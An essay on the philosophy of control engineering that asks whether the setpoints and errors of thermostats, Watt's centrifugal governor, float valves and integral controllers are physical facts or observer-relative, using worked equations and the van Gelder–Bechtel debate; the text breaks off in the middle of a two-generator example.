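# Are the setpoints and error signals of governors and thermostats objective or observer-relative?

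## The question and the ideas needed to answer it

A feedback controller senses a quantity and acts to oppose its departures from some value. A room thermostat does this with temperature by switching a furnace on and off, and a steam engine's governor does it with speed by opening and closing the steam valve. In engineering terms, the controlled variable is the quantity the device keeps steady, and the reference value is the value near which it keeps that quantity. For thermostats and bodies, the everyday word for the reference value is setpoint. The error is the difference between the reference value and the sensed value.

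The definitions become hard to apply when a thermostat is slightly inaccurate. Suppose the dial is set to 20 °C but the room settles at 22 every day. If the setpoint is the temperature near which the device holds the room, it is 22 and the dial is wrong. If it is the temperature the occupant asked for, it is 20 and the room is too warm. The furnace's behaviour seems to support 22, because the furnace lights when the room cools to 21, which is still a degree too warm by the dial. But the occupant never asked for 22, and a repairman would call the two-degree difference a fault.

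Are setpoint and error facts about the device, as its mass is, or do they come from the people who design, calibrate and describe it? Philosophers call the second possibility "observer-relative", a term John Searle in particular made familiar. A feature of a thing is observer-relative if it exists only relative to the descriptions, interests or purposes of someone who uses or observes the thing. It is intrinsic if the thing has it regardless of what anyone thinks of the thing or wants from it.

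### The block diagram

Control engineers draw such devices in a standard diagram, with boxes for components and arrows for the signals between them. The textbook chapter *An Overview and Brief History of Feedback Control* introduces it with a household furnace. The house is the process, and its output, y, is the room temperature, which a sensor measures. The reference value, r, enters from the left. The comparator, drawn as a small circle, subtracts the sensed value from r to give the error, e = r − y. The controller turns the error into a correction, u. In the simplest case the correction is proportional to the error, u = K × e, where the gain K sets how strongly the device responds to a given error. An actuator, here the furnace, carries out the correction. A disturbance, an outside influence that would change the controlled variable if the controller did nothing, enters from the side.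 For the house, it is the heat that leaks out through the walls and roof.

A furnace that is either on or off is not a proportional device, so for its arithmetic the chapter turns to the cruise control of a car. One degree of throttle adds 10 mph, and each 1% of uphill grade takes off 5, so that y = 10u − 5w, where w is the grade in percent. The controller has a gain of 10, so that u = 10(r − y). Putting the second equation into the first gives

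y = (100/101) r − (5/101) w.

With r at 65 and the road level, the car does about 64.4 mph. It falls short because this controller opens the throttle only in proportion to the error, so with no error the throttle would close and the car would slow down. A 1% grade slows the car by another 0.05 mph. With a throttle position fixed in advance and no feedback, the same grade would slow it by 5 mph.

According to a footnote in the chapter, engineers commonly raise the reference to 101/100 of its old value if the leftover error is too large. The controller then receives 65.65, and on the level the car does 65, described in the footnote as the "true desired value". Setpoint, reference and desired input are equated in an earlier footnote, but this does not hold for the adjusted cruise control, where the reference r is 65.65 and the driver wants 65. The adjustment is sound engineering, but it leaves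 a permanent error of 0.65 mph in the diagram that nobody wants to remove.

The reference value r cannot be read off the car's behaviour alone. The adjusted controller obeys u = 10(65.65 − y), which equals 656.5 − 10y and can also be written as u = 6.5 + 10(65 − y). In the last form, the reference value is 65, the error at cruising speed is zero, and the controller supplies a standing 6.5 degrees of throttle. A reference of 60 would work as well, with a standing term of 56.5. These are all the same function of speed, so the car settles at the same speed under each, and no road test could favour one over another. Inspecting the car's insides might. If the car contains a memory cell that stores 65.65 and a circuit that subtracts the measured speed from it, there is good reason to prefer the first form.

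### A diagram with no matching parts

Many controllers have no such memory cell and no such circuit. According to *Historical Introduction*, a chapter from a control theory textbook for physicists, all regulators before 1900 were direct acting, meaning that the element that measured the quantity also had to change it. Engineers slowly came to treat sensor, controller and actuator as separate things only after that. In a later electrical controller, with its boxes and wires, one can identify the part that corresponds to each block of the diagram, but in Watt's steam engine nothing in particular separates the controller's parts from the engine's.

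The oldest known feedback device shows how much the hardware can differ from the drawing. *The Origins of Feedback Control* (Mayr, 1970) traces it to Ktesibios, a mechanic in Alexandria in the third century BC. To tell the time, his water clock needed a slow, even trickle of water into a tank. Since water runs faster out of a full vessel than out of a nearly empty one, Ktesibios put a small vessel ahead of the tank and used a float to keep the water level in that vessel constant. The float rises and falls with the water, reducing the inflow as it rises and letting more in as it sinks. No original records survive, and modern reconstructions rest on Vitruvius and on later Arab clocks. In one museum's version, *The hydraulic clock of Ktesibios*, the valve is a cone on the float itself, so the part that senses the level and the part that corrects it move together.

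Mayr's block diagram of this regulator has three blocks: the valve, the regulating vessel and the float. Supply pressure enters as the disturbance, and the water level comes out as the controlled variable. An arrow on the left is labelled "command signal", which Mayr explains as the desired position of the float. It meets the float's actual position at a junction with a plus and a minus sign. The caption says that the blocks represent physical components, but the junction is not a block, and no component of the clock corresponds to it. As the float goes up, the gap narrows, but nothing in the vessel stores a desired position or subtracts one position from another.

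In the clock, the command signal could best be taken to refer to the geometry: the height of the inlet, the taper of the cone, and how deep the float sits in the water. Together with the supply pressure and the rate of outflow, the geometry determines the level at which as much water comes in as goes out. This level varies with the supply pressure, because at a higher pressure the same inflow needs a narrower gap, so the float rests slightly higher. Calling one of these levels the desired one adds something that the vessel does not contain.

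The diagram can still describe the device's behaviour correctly, even if its signals and blocks don't each correspond to a physical part. As Mayr points out, one can derive a differential equation for that behaviour by treating the signals as variables and the blocks as functions.

*Historical Introduction* calls a feedback loop "a theoretical construct imposed on a system", but sets two conditions for one. The two halves of the loop must be physically distinct systems, so that one could freeze the first and watch the second. The influence must also take time, with the response coming after the measurement. The chapter describes these as rules of thumb, but they rule out some systems, such as a pendulum. When a pendulum is pushed slightly to one side, the force pulling it back is proportional to its displacement. One can write that force as K(r − y), where r is the lowest point of the swing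 and y is the bob's position, and draw a feedback diagram around it. But the pendulum is a single bob on a string, with no second system to freeze, so by this test it is not a feedback loop.

A real loop does not need a reference value either. In *Feedback Systems*, Åström and Murray (2006) use the word feedback for any case in which two or more dynamical systems are connected so that each influences the other. Their definition includes no reference value r or error e. The American Institute of Electrical Engineers, in a 1951 definition that Mayr quotes, also required that a feedback control system "tends to maintain a prescribed relationship of one system variable to another" by comparing the two and using the difference. We can establish that the float valve is a case of feedback in Åström and Murray's sense by observing that the water and float influence each other. To meet the Institute's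 definition, we must also find a prescription and a comparison, which Mayr had to draw in without a part to attach them to.

### Three claims in one word

The modern flush toilet contains a valve much like Ktesibios's. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a book chapter on the history of feedback, points out that most tanks have a line inside marking the best water level for a flush. If the water stops above or below the line, the owner can change where it stops by sliding the float along the link that joins it to the valve.

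Someone who calls the tank's setpoint observer-relative could mean any of three things by it.

Calling a setpoint observer-relative might mean that its value depends on the choice of variables and labels. This was true of r in the cruise control, which could be 65.65, 65 or 60 depending on how one wrote the equation. A change of units alone doesn't make the value observer-relative, because 20 °C and 68 °F are the same temperature. The claim might instead mean that a designer or user set the value, as a toilet's owner does by moving the float. Or it might mean that missing the value matters only by someone's standard. Too little water makes a poor flush and too much runs off through the overflow. Both are bad for the household, but neither is good or bad for the tank.

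The tank helps to distinguish these claims because it has a painted line as well as a water level. Repainting the line an inch higher doesn't change where the water stops, but moving the float does, whether or not anyone looks. So the line marks the level somebody wants, while the height at which the water stops is a physical fact about the tank, even though somebody set it.

A property that somebody chose can still be a fact about the thing that has it. Suppose a sculptor decides that a statue will weigh 300 kilograms, though she could have chosen 200. Once the statue is cast, a scale will show 300 for anyone who weighs it, including people who have never heard of her or who would rather call it 661 pounds. The weight came from her choice, but it doesn't depend on how anyone describes it. If the gallery floor can bear only 250 kilograms, the statue is too heavy by the standard of people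 who want both the statue and the floor, but its weight is a fact whatever they want.

The fact that a designer chose the setpoint does not by itself show that the setpoint depends on how one describes the device. It may still depend on that in a particular case. There is a fair argument that the float valve contains no reference value, but it relies on the valve having no part that holds one, not on Ktesibios having built it. A reference value can also be purely a way of talking when no one chose it, as when someone calls the point where a pendulum comes to rest its reference value.

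*Historical Introduction* remarks that control theorists try to make a system behave better, and that the word "better" implies a human element, or at least an active agent. That seems right, but it leaves open whether the value at which the system settles is a physical fact.

### The main answers

Four answers recur in the literature.

One view is that a device's setpoint is a physical fact, fixed by how the device works. *The Engineering of Purpose* attributes a related view to Arturo Rosenblueth, Norbert Wiener and Julian Bigelow, who in 1943 explained purposeful behaviour in machines by present causes that act in a loop.

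Another answer is that the observer imposes the setpoint. In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) take this view of what they call the good set, the set of states that counts as success.

A third answer is that the value is real but derives from the designer or user. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) treats a thermostat's setpoint as a minimal mandate, and so classes the thermostat as a delegated system rather than an agent.

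The fourth is that only living things have such a value intrinsically. *A Matter of Time* (2026) argues that someone outside a machine specifies its goal, whereas an organism generates its own most basic goal, which is to stay viable.

Some of these answers can be true together because they are about different things. In Virgo and colleagues' thermostat example, the good set is every state in which the temperature lies between 19 and 25 °C. On their account, whether the room stays in that range is physical and in principle testable, but nothing physical makes that range the one that ought to hold. Someone who says it is a plain fact that the miscalibrated thermostat holds its room at 22 °C can accept all of this. In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether a thermostat is an agent depends on a standard for what counts as a meaningful goal, on where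 one draws the system's boundary, and on which variables one uses to describe it. Their view is harder to accommodate because it involves the first of the three claims as well as the last.

The view that a thermostat gets its setpoint from its designer conflicts with the view that an observer imposes it. Suppose everyone who knew what a particular thermostat was for has died, and it goes on switching a furnace in an empty house. If its setpoint came from the designer, it is hard to see why the thermostat would have lost it. If an observer has to impose the setpoint, the house stays near 22°C but the thermostat has no setpoint until someone walks in and assigns one.

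## Watt's governor: a regulated speed with no stored setpoint

A visitor to the empty house could read the thermostat's setpoint, 20 °C, off its dial. The centrifugal governor that James Watt fitted to his steam engines in the 1780s keeps the engine close to a steady speed, but it has no dial, and no part of it is marked with the speed at which the engine ought to run. If the governor has a setpoint, we have to work out what it could be from the mechanism.

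### How the governor works

In a cotton mill, the engine's pistons turn a heavy flywheel that drives the spinning and weaving machines. The flywheel's speed varies with the steam pressure and with the load, the resistance of whatever machines are running. A throttle valve in the steam pipe can compensate for both. But *What else could it be?* (2010), a blog post on the governor as a model for psychology, points out that somebody would have to adjust the valve by just the right amount at just the right time.

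Watt had the engine adjust its own valve. According to *Representations and Cognitive Explanations* (Bechtel, 1998), Watt took the mechanism from windmills. Gears connect a vertical spindle to the flywheel, so the spindle turns at a speed proportional to the engine's. Two arms hang from hinges on the spindle, each with a metal ball at its end. As the spindle turns faster, the arms swing outward and rise. A linkage from the arms closes the throttle valve as they rise and opens it as they fall.

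Suppose the weavers stop some of their looms. The engine has less to drive and speeds up, the balls rise, and the valve lets in less steam. The engine then slows down, but not to its old speed. With fewer looms running, the valve has to stay partly closed, so the arms have to stay raised, and they stay raised only if the spindle turns faster than before. So the engine runs somewhat faster under a light load than under a heavy one. Engineers call this fall in steady speed as the load increases "droop".

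### A steady speed for each load

Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, describe the governor with equations from the mathematician Lev Pontryagin. Let ψ be the angle between the arms and the spindle, which is zero when the arms hang straight down. Let ω be the speed of the engine's flywheel and n the gear ratio, so that the spindle turns at nω. (The paper uses one letter both for the spindle's speed and for the speed at which the arms swing outward. Writing nω for the spindle keeps the two apart.) The arms obey

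ψ″ = (nω)² sin ψ cos ψ − (g/l) sin ψ − (b/m) ψ′,

where ψ′ and ψ″ are the velocity and acceleration of the arm angle, g is gravitational acceleration, l is the length of an arm, m is the mass of a ball and b is a friction constant. The first term is the outward effect of the rotation, the second is the pull of gravity, and the third is friction. For the flywheel,

I ω′ = k cos ψ − G.

Here ω′ is the rate at which the engine's speed changes, I is the flywheel's moment of inertia, which measures how hard it is to speed up or slow down, and G is the torque of the load. The steam supplies the torque k cos ψ, which equals k when the arms hang straight down and the valve is fully open, and falls as the arms rise.

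In a steady state nothing is changing, so ψ′, ψ″ and ω′ are all zero. That leaves two conditions:

cos ψ₀ = G/k

(nω₀)² = g/(l cos ψ₀)

The first condition is that the steam's torque equals the load. The second gives the only spindle speed at which the balls stay at the angle ψ₀. So the load determines the angle, and the angle determines the speed. The results below assume arms 0.3 metres long and a gear ratio of 1.

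| Load as a fraction of k (G/k) | Steady arm angle | Steady speed (rpm) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 45.6° | 65.3 |
| 0.8 | 36.9° | 61.1 |
| 0.9 | 25.8° | 57.6 |

The steady speed varies with the inverse square root of the load, so 1% more load lowers the speed by about half a percent. The mass of the balls cancels out of the conditions, so heavier balls would give the same three speeds. The speeds do depend on gravity. On the Moon, the same engine and governor under a load of 0.8k would settle at about 25 rpm.

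Trinks (1919), in *Governors and the Governing of Prime Movers*, measures droop as the difference between the governor's equilibrium speeds at no load and at full load, divided by their average. By this measure, the drop from 65.3 to 57.6 rpm in the table is a droop of about 12.5%. In one of his examples, droop is 10% if the valve uses the whole travel of the sliding collar on the spindle, but 5% if the valve goes from no load to full load over only the middle part of that travel, between 102.5 and 97.5 rpm. The spindle and the weights are the same in both cases, so droop depends on how the valve is attached as well as on the governor.

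The two conditions give the speed at which the engine can run steadily, but it may never settle there. If the arms have too little friction, they overshoot each time and the engine keeps speeding up and slowing down. Pontryagin's equations imply that, for small departures from the steady state, the engine settles only if b/m is greater than 2G/(Iω₀).

The arms don't move until the speed has changed enough for the force on them to overcome the friction in the governor and the valve, so each arm position goes with a narrow band of speeds. Trinks adds that the engine's vibration can partly or wholly cancel this friction. The table therefore idealises the relation between speed and arm position by leaving out this band, which is as physical as the relation itself.

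### One curve and several possible setpoints

Suppose a mill usually runs at a load of 0.8k. Its owner would probably say that the governor is set for 61 rpm, and that the engine runs 3.5 rpm slow when extra looms raise the load to 0.9k. A second mill has an identical engine and governor but usually runs at 0.7k. Its owner would say that the governor is set for 65 rpm, and that the engine runs about 4 rpm slow at 0.8k. So when both engines turn at 61.1 rpm under the same load, one is on its setpoint and the other has an error.

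The governor has no single setpoint until somebody specifies which load is normal. The two owners differ only in that choice, so neither is mistaken, and no measurement of the engines could decide between them.

The curve of speed against load depends on things like the length of the arms, the gears and the valve, not on which load an owner considers normal. If both owners fitted a brake to the flywheel, varied its resistance and read off the speeds, they would get the same table.

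I don't think the need to name a load makes the steady speed observer-relative in any troubling way. Water boils at 100 °C at sea level and at about 93 °C on a mountain 2,000 metres high. A convention lets people say "the boiling point of water" without mentioning pressure, but the temperature at which water boils is still a fact about water and pressure. Likewise, "61.1 rpm at a load of 0.8k" is a complete statement of fact about the engine and its governor, and a convention only lets people leave out the load. The comparison is limited, though, because the mill owner says that an engine at 57.6 rpm is too slow, while nobody says that water boiling at 93 °C is boiling at the wrong temperature.

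One speed is physically distinctive. At 54.6 rpm, the balls first leave the vertical, and below that speed the arms hang straight down and the governor does nothing. But the engine runs faster than this at every load lighter than k, so it would be odd to call 54.6 rpm the speed that the governor maintains. Another candidate for the maintained speed is the speed at the load the engine has carried most often. That speed depends on the engine's history, and it would change if the mill bought more looms, even if nobody touched the governor.

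### Whether the arms measure the speed

An error requires a sensed value as well as a reference value. The governor responds to speed, but some philosophers deny that it senses or measures speed.

Tim van Gelder made the governor famous in philosophy in 1995, when he used it to argue that a mind need not work like a digital computer. He contrasted it with an imaginary computational governor that follows a list of instructions. This device measures the speed of the flywheel and compares it with the desired speed. If they differ, it measures the steam pressure, calculates the change in pressure needed and the valve adjustment that would produce it, adjusts the valve and starts again. It would have a setpoint and an error in the plainest sense, because it would store the desired speed and compute the discrepancy when it compared the two speeds.

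Watt's governor has no second step, and on van Gelder's view it has no first step either, because the angle of the arms doesn't represent the engine's speed. Bechtel sets out four of van Gelder's arguments against treating the angle as a representation and answers each of them.

Van Gelder observes that engineers' standard explanations of the governor never mention representations, and he concludes that the idea adds nothing to the explanation. Bechtel replies that the explanations rely on the idea without using the word. Because the valve can't respond directly to the flywheel's speed, Watt added a spindle and arms to convert the speed into an arm angle that the valve linkage can use. To understand the governor, a person first needs to see that the arm angle registers the speed. Trinks's textbook supports Bechtel. It describes every governor as both a measuring device and a motor, and it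 devotes a chapter to the centrifugal governor as a speed counter.

Two of van Gelder's other arguments concern correlation. He pointed out that a correlation between arm angle and speed would not be enough to make one a representation of the other. Bechtel agrees, but adds that the angle also has a user, the valve, which Watt arranged to respond to the angle as an indicator of speed. Van Gelder then denied that angle and speed are even properly correlated, because the arms lag behind the flywheel whenever the speed changes. To Bechtel, this means only that the arms sometimes misrepresent the speed, as a representation can. A mercury thermometer also lags behind the temperature of the air around it, and we still say that it measures temperature.

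Van Gelder thought his deepest argument was that arm angle and engine speed continuously determine each other, a relationship he considered too subtle to describe as one thing standing in for another. Bechtel sees no reason why a stand-in can't influence the thing it stands in for. I think he is right, because every working feedback loop involves the same mutual influence. A thermostat's thermometer affects the room's temperature through the furnace, and it would be strange to conclude that the thermometer no longer measures that temperature.

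Hutson (2021), in *Representation in Dynamical Systems*, suggests that people also resist Bechtel's view because the arms push the valve shut as well as carrying information about speed, so the whole thing looks like ordinary mechanics. He proposes that something is a representation if one can separate its informational content from the physical form it has in a given system. The governor seems to pass this test. In what Trinks calls a relay governor, the arms are too weak to move the valve, so they release fluid pressure or some other source of power that moves it, and the valve still follows the speed.

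Bechtel's account relies on the designer. He adopts an analysis in which a representation has the function of carrying certain information and gets that function from the biological or social process that selected it. For the governor, that process was Watt's design work. If a storm in a scrapyard assembled an identical governor, it would regulate an engine equally well, but its arms would not have that function. Whether the arms are representations therefore depends on the governor's history rather than on who observes it.

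Bechtel and van Gelder disagree only about whether the governor represents the engine's actual speed. Bechtel's diagram of the governor includes the speed of the flywheel, the angle of the arms and the valve that uses the angle, but nothing that represents the desired speed. So even if Bechtel is right, the governor has a sensed value but no reference value to subtract it from, and if van Gelder is right, it has neither. Either way, the governor does not represent an error.

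### The force on the balls

However, an error signal need not be a representation. It could be a force that moves the valve and varies with the difference between two speeds.

Trinks describes such a force. In nearly all the governors of his time, the quantity to be measured produces a force, and a known force from springs or weights balances it. When the quantity changes, the forces no longer cancel, and once the difference is large enough to overcome friction it moves the valve. In Watt's governor, the rotation drives the balls outward and their weight pulls them back. If the arms are momentarily at rest, Pontryagin's equation for them becomes

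ψ″ = sin ψ cos ψ × [(nω)² − g/(l cos ψ)].

The bracket contains a real subtraction: the square of the spindle's actual speed minus the square of the speed at which the balls would stay at their present angle. If the spindle is turning faster than this second speed, the balls rise and the valve starts to close. If it is turning more slowly, they fall.

The second term changes as the arms move, so it is not a fixed setpoint that the hinged arms compare with the engine's speed. Suppose the engine is running at 61.1 rpm under a load of 0.8k when the load rises to 0.9k. The engine slows. Keeping the arms at 36.9° takes 61.1 rpm, so when the speed has dropped to 60 rpm, the balls are falling. As the angle decreases, so does the speed needed to keep the arms there. When the engine has settled again, the arms are at 25.8°, the speed is 57.6 rpm, and the difference in the bracket is zero.

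The physical quantity that drives the governor's correction doesn't measure the departure from 61.1 rpm or any other fixed speed. The first mill's owner would say that an error of 3.5 rpm remains, even though the force that moves the valve has disappeared. In the cruise control with a subtraction circuit, a leftover error signal helps to hold the throttle open, whereas in the governor the lower position of the arms holds the valve further open, and there is no measurable leftover signal.

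As with the cruise control, one can describe the governor's behaviour using more than one reference speed. Near 61.1 rpm, the steady valve opening falls roughly linearly as the speed rises. One can therefore write it as a constant plus a gain times (61.1 − speed), or as a different constant plus the same gain times (65.3 − speed). But Watt's governor stores no number that could decide between these descriptions.

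### The governor as a predictor

Baltieri and colleagues showed that the governor also fits a much richer description, drawn from active inference. This theory from neuroscience holds that an animal acts to reduce the mismatch between what it senses and what it predicts. The animal's goals take the form of predictions, so an animal that strongly predicts it will be warm reduces the mismatch by moving somewhere warm. Baltieri and colleagues chose the governor because van Gelder had made it the standard example of a device without internal representations.

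They begin by treating the angle of the governor's arms, rather than the engine's speed, as the quantity the governor senses and regulates. Engineers usually say it regulates speed. They argue that the two descriptions are equivalent because the angle increases steadily with the speed. This is true once the engine has settled. While the speed is changing, the arms lag behind, as van Gelder pointed out, so a given speed can correspond to more than one angle.

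They then write down a generative model, which is a set of assumptions about how the sensed quantity comes about:

ψ = x + z

x′ = −α(x − ψ₀) + w

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, and z is noise in its measurement. In the second equation, x returns towards ψ₀ at a rate set by α, with further uncertainty w. As before, ψ₀ is the steady angle for the current load.

From these assumptions they derive a cost called variational free energy. If z and w are Gaussian, it is approximately

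F ≈ ½[π_z(ψ − μ)² + π_w(μ′ + α(μ − ψ₀))²],

plus a term that is constant when the noise levels are. The estimate of x is μ, and μ′ is its estimated rate of change. The weights π_z and π_w are precisions, meaning that each is larger when the corresponding noise is smaller. The imagined agent has two ways to reduce F. It can revise its estimate μ, or it can perform an action, a, that changes the sensed angle ψ.

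The value of α decides which of these it does. If α is small, the estimate can follow whatever angle the arms happen to have, and the equations describe a passive observer. If α is very large, the second term dominates and pins the estimate to ψ₀. What remains is to bring the arms to that angle, and the rule for action becomes

a′ = −k_a (∂ψ/∂a) π_z (ψ − ψ₀),

where a′ is the rate at which the action changes, k_a is a learning rate and ∂ψ/∂a is the effect of the action on the angle. Baltieri and colleagues assume a large α. They then set k_a to 1, π_z to k/I and ∂ψ/∂a to sin ψ₀, which gives

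a′ = −sin ψ₀ (k/I)(ψ − ψ₀).

Simplifying Pontryagin's model near its steady state gives exactly this equation for the flywheel's acceleration. The governor's engine therefore behaves as if an agent were minimising its prediction error.

The match is less impressive than it sounds, because they chose the constants to produce it, as they make fairly clear. Setting π_z to k/I means that a heavier flywheel makes the measurement of the arm angle noisier, and I see no physical reason why it should. The flywheel's inertia has to appear in the final equation, and they were free to put it in the precision. The action also changes meaning. It starts as the opening of the valve, but in the last equation a′ corresponds to the engine's acceleration.

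The load sets the new reference value, ψ₀, whereas in an ordinary controller a change of load is a disturbance that leaves the reference value unchanged. When the load rises from 0.8k to 0.9k, ψ₀ drops at once from 36.9° to 25.8°, before any part of the governor has moved. The arms are then 11 degrees too high, and the engine has to slow down for the error to disappear. Measured against ψ₀, this slowing is the correction, but for the mill owner who wants 61.1 rpm, it is the fault that the governor was supposed to prevent.

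The two descriptions also differ on how well the governor works. With a fixed reference of 61.1 rpm, it has a permanent error at every load except one. With a reference of ψ₀, it has no error in any steady state, because ψ₀ is by definition the angle at which the arms come to rest. The second description therefore doesn't show droop, although the engine still loses 3.5 rpm. The governor's error is most clearly observer-relative here, because two correct descriptions of the same engine at the same moment can differ on whether there is an error.

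### How much of this belongs to the observer

Baltieri and colleagues conclude that it would be a category mistake to look for the generative model inside the governor. The model is a tool scientists use to describe the governor, and treating it as part of the governor would be an example of what the physicist E. T. Jaynes called the mind projection fallacy. They compare this to saying that an electron calculates its distance from another electron and then applies the force required by Coulomb's law.

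The paper is plainly right about most of its additions. The noise terms z and w express somebody's uncertainty, and no part of the governor is uncertain about anything. The parameter α must be large for the derivation to work, but it has no particular value. Replacing one very large value with another would make no difference to the engine, just as moving the painted line in the toilet tank would make no difference to the water level.

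Unlike the observer's additions, the steady angle ψ₀ was in Pontryagin's model before anyone mentioned predictions. The load and the steam torque determine it, and if it changes, the arms come to rest at a different angle. None of the observer's additions appear in the final equation. Its right-hand side contains only the arm angle, the steady angle, the steam constant and the flywheel's inertia, all of which an engineer could measure.

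Even the prediction error has a physical counterpart. Since G = k cos ψ₀, the flywheel equation becomes I ω′ = k(cos ψ − cos ψ₀), where the right-hand side is the steam's torque minus the load's. In the example, with the arms still at 36.9° and the load already at 0.9k, the steam's torque is 0.1k less than the load's, so the engine slows. (The simplified equation gives a difference of 0.084k because it assumes small departures from the steady state, and 11° is rather large.) These torques act on the shaft whether or not anyone describes them, but calling their difference an error requires regarding the new steady state as the one the engine ought to reach.

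So the conclusion that such terms belong to the observer applies to the generative model and the words "prediction" and "error", but not to the equilibrium. I don't think Baltieri and colleagues would deny this, since they explicitly target the generative model. However, a reader could easily think that everything in the equation is a matter of interpretation.

"The governor's setpoint" is shorthand for a property of the whole assembly of engine and governor. In a footnote, Baltieri and colleagues remark that one could equally well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment, with the engine acting to control what it observes of the governor. The equilibrium conditions allow this because they include the load, the steam, the gears and the arms together. If an engineer takes the governor off the engine and spins it on a test bench, it still has a definite arm angle for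 each speed, but it no longer has a speed at which it settles.

There may be good reasons to prefer the usual assignment of roles. Baltieri and colleagues mention a proposal to define agents by an asymmetry in how they interact with their surroundings, but leave it for later work. There is an asymmetry here, since an engine will run without a governor, though badly, and Watt added the governor to regulate the engine's speed. But the engine's ability to run alone doesn't make the governor an agent, and the reason the governor was added is a fact about Watt's purposes.

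An engine can also settle at a steady speed without being regulated, just as a marble can come to rest in a bowl without the bowl being a controller. Trinks notes that a ship's engine usually needs a governor only as a safety device. The water's resistance to the propeller grows roughly as the square of the speed, so the engine can run at only one speed for any given supply of steam.

In Pontryagin's model, by contrast, the load on the mill engine is the same at every speed. If someone disconnects the linkage and fixes the valve so that the steam supplies exactly 0.8k, the engine will keep whatever speed it has under a load of 0.8k, whether 40 rpm or 80. If the load drops to 0.79k, the engine will speed up until something breaks. With the linkage reconnected and enough friction at the arms, it settles at 61.1 rpm under a load of 0.8k and about 61.4 rpm under 0.79k.

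## Governors that return to one exact speed

By the standard in the physicist James Clerk Maxwell's *On Governors* (1868), Watt's device is not a governor. When the load falls, the engine settles at a slightly higher speed, 61.4 rpm instead of 61.1 in the last example. Maxwell, following the engineer C. W. Siemens, called such devices moderators. With a moderator, extra driving power still makes the machine run faster, but much less than it would without one. A true governor returns the machine to the same speed after any change in driving power or load within the machine's working limits.

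Moderators and governors differ in what their spinning weights act on. In a moderator, the weights act directly on the brake or valve, so each steady speed corresponds to one brake position. In a governor, they drive a second mechanism, which keeps tightening the brake while the machine is above a certain speed and loosening it while the machine is below. The brake can therefore settle in many positions, but it stops moving only when the machine runs at that speed.

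### Jenkin's governor

Maxwell's equation for a machine with a moderator is, in slightly modernised notation,

M v′ = P − R − F(v − V),

where v is the machine's speed, M its inertia, P the driving power, R the resistance and F the strength of the moderator. Maxwell calls V the normal speed, but the machine settles at V + (P − R)/F, so it runs at V only when P happens to equal R. As with the cruise control's reference value, one can choose a different V and adjust R to match.

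In a governor, the force F(v − V) also pushes a separate movable piece. If z is the position of that piece and Gz is the braking resistance it applies, then

B z″ = F(v − V) − Y z′

M v′ = P − R − F(v − V) − Gz,

where B is the inertia of the piece and Y is the drag on it. When nothing is changing, the first equation gives v = V and the second gives Gz = P − R. A heavier load therefore leaves the steady speed alone and shifts the brake.

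Maxwell's main example is a governor by the engineer Fleeming Jenkin. It kept a coil spinning steadily in the experiments that determined the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, according to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*. A spinning piece rubs against the rim of a loose wheel and tends to drag it round. A spring holds the piece back, so the rubbing begins only above some speed V₁. A hanging weight W pulls the wheel the other way. As the wheel turns in one direction it puts the brake on, and in the other it takes the brake off. The friction balances the weight at the speed

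V = V₁ + W/F.

No part of this governor stores V. The spring determines V₁, the weight supplies W, and F depends on how slippery the rim is. Maxwell counted this dependence on friction as a drawback, because nobody can keep two rubbing surfaces in the same condition. Suppose V₁ is 55 rpm and W/F is 5, so the machine runs at 60. If the rim becomes 10% more slippery, W/F rises to about 5.6 and the machine runs at 60.6. The governor then restores 60.6 rpm after every change of load as exactly as it used to restore 60.

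Unlike Watt's governor, Jenkin's has a force that measures how far the speed is from one fixed value, V. This force is the friction on the wheel minus the pull of the weight, and under every load it is zero at V, positive above it and negative below it. The friction actually grows with the square of the speed, but Maxwell treats it as linear because the speed varies so little. This approximation changes the size of the force at 61 rpm, but not the speed at which the force is zero.

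The machine must also settle, and Maxwell's condition for this is (Y/B)(F/M + Y/B) > G/B, which fails if there is no drag on the movable piece. Jenkin had adjusted his governor to correct the speed faster and faster, until it began what Maxwell calls a dancing motion and the main shaft jerked. Increasing the drag fixed this, which is why the weight hangs in a viscous liquid.

### Integral control

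If the liquid is thick enough, the inertia of the wheel hardly matters, and the first of the governor's equations reduces to z′ = (F/Y)(v − V). The brake moves at a rate proportional to the error. Engineers now call this integral control, because the correction at any moment is the accumulated total, or integral, of past errors. In the notation of the block diagram,

du/dt = K(r − y).

The correction u can stop changing only where y = r. The load doesn't appear in the equation, but it does affect the value at which u settles. In the earlier cruise control, the speed was 10u − 5w, where w is the grade in percent. With integral control and r at 65, the throttle settles at 6.5 degrees on a level road and at 7 degrees on a 1% grade, and the car does 65 mph on both.

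The reference value r need not correspond to a separate part. Suppose a controller obeys

du/dt = c − K × y,

with c = 30 and K = 0.5. It comes to rest at c/K, which is 60 rpm. Perhaps a small motor opens the valve at a constant rate while the sensor's signal closes it at a rate proportional to the speed. Neither the motor nor the sensor holds the number 60.

If the sensor reads 10% high, the controller comes to rest where 0.5 × 1.1 × y = 30, at about 54.5 rpm. One engineer may say that the reference is 60, the gain is 0.5 and the sensor is faulty. Another, who has never seen the sensor's scale, may say that the reference is 54.5 and the gain is 0.55. They divide the same behaviour differently between reference, gain and sensor, but they must agree that the engine will run at about 54.5 rpm.

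One can still write the original controller with another reference, as du/dt = 0.5(65 − y) − 2.5, just as one could with the cruise control. But in every version the correction stops changing at 60 rpm, whatever the load. A proportional controller has no such speed, because its correction stops changing at whatever steady speed the load leads to. With integral control, one can therefore define the reference value as the value of y at which u stops changing under every load, without asking what anybody wants. Adopting this definition is a choice, but that doesn't affect which speed it picks out.

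Cells contain controllers of the same form. *A biomolecular proportional integral controller based on feedback regulations of protein level* describes the usual arrangement. The regulated output speeds up or slows down the production of a molecule, and enzymes working at full capacity break that molecule down at a constant rate. The amount of the molecule stops changing only when production equals that rate, which happens at one level of the output.

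### Two generators on one network

Power engineers call a governor with integral control isochronous. A generator's electrical frequency is proportional to its speed, so an isochronous governor on an isolated emergency generator returns the frequency to, say, 60 Hz after every change in load. According to Overbye's *Lecture 13*, from a course on power system stability, this stops working when two such generators supply the same network, because their setpoints are "never exactly equal". Each governor accumulates an error, which makes one push the frequency up and the other push it down.

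A simple model shows what a small difference can do. Suppose both dials read 60 Hz, but running alone one governor would hold 60.00 and the other 60.02. Each changes its generator's output by 10 MW per second for every hertz of error:

du₁/dt = 10(60.00 − f)

du₂/dt = 10(60.02 − f)

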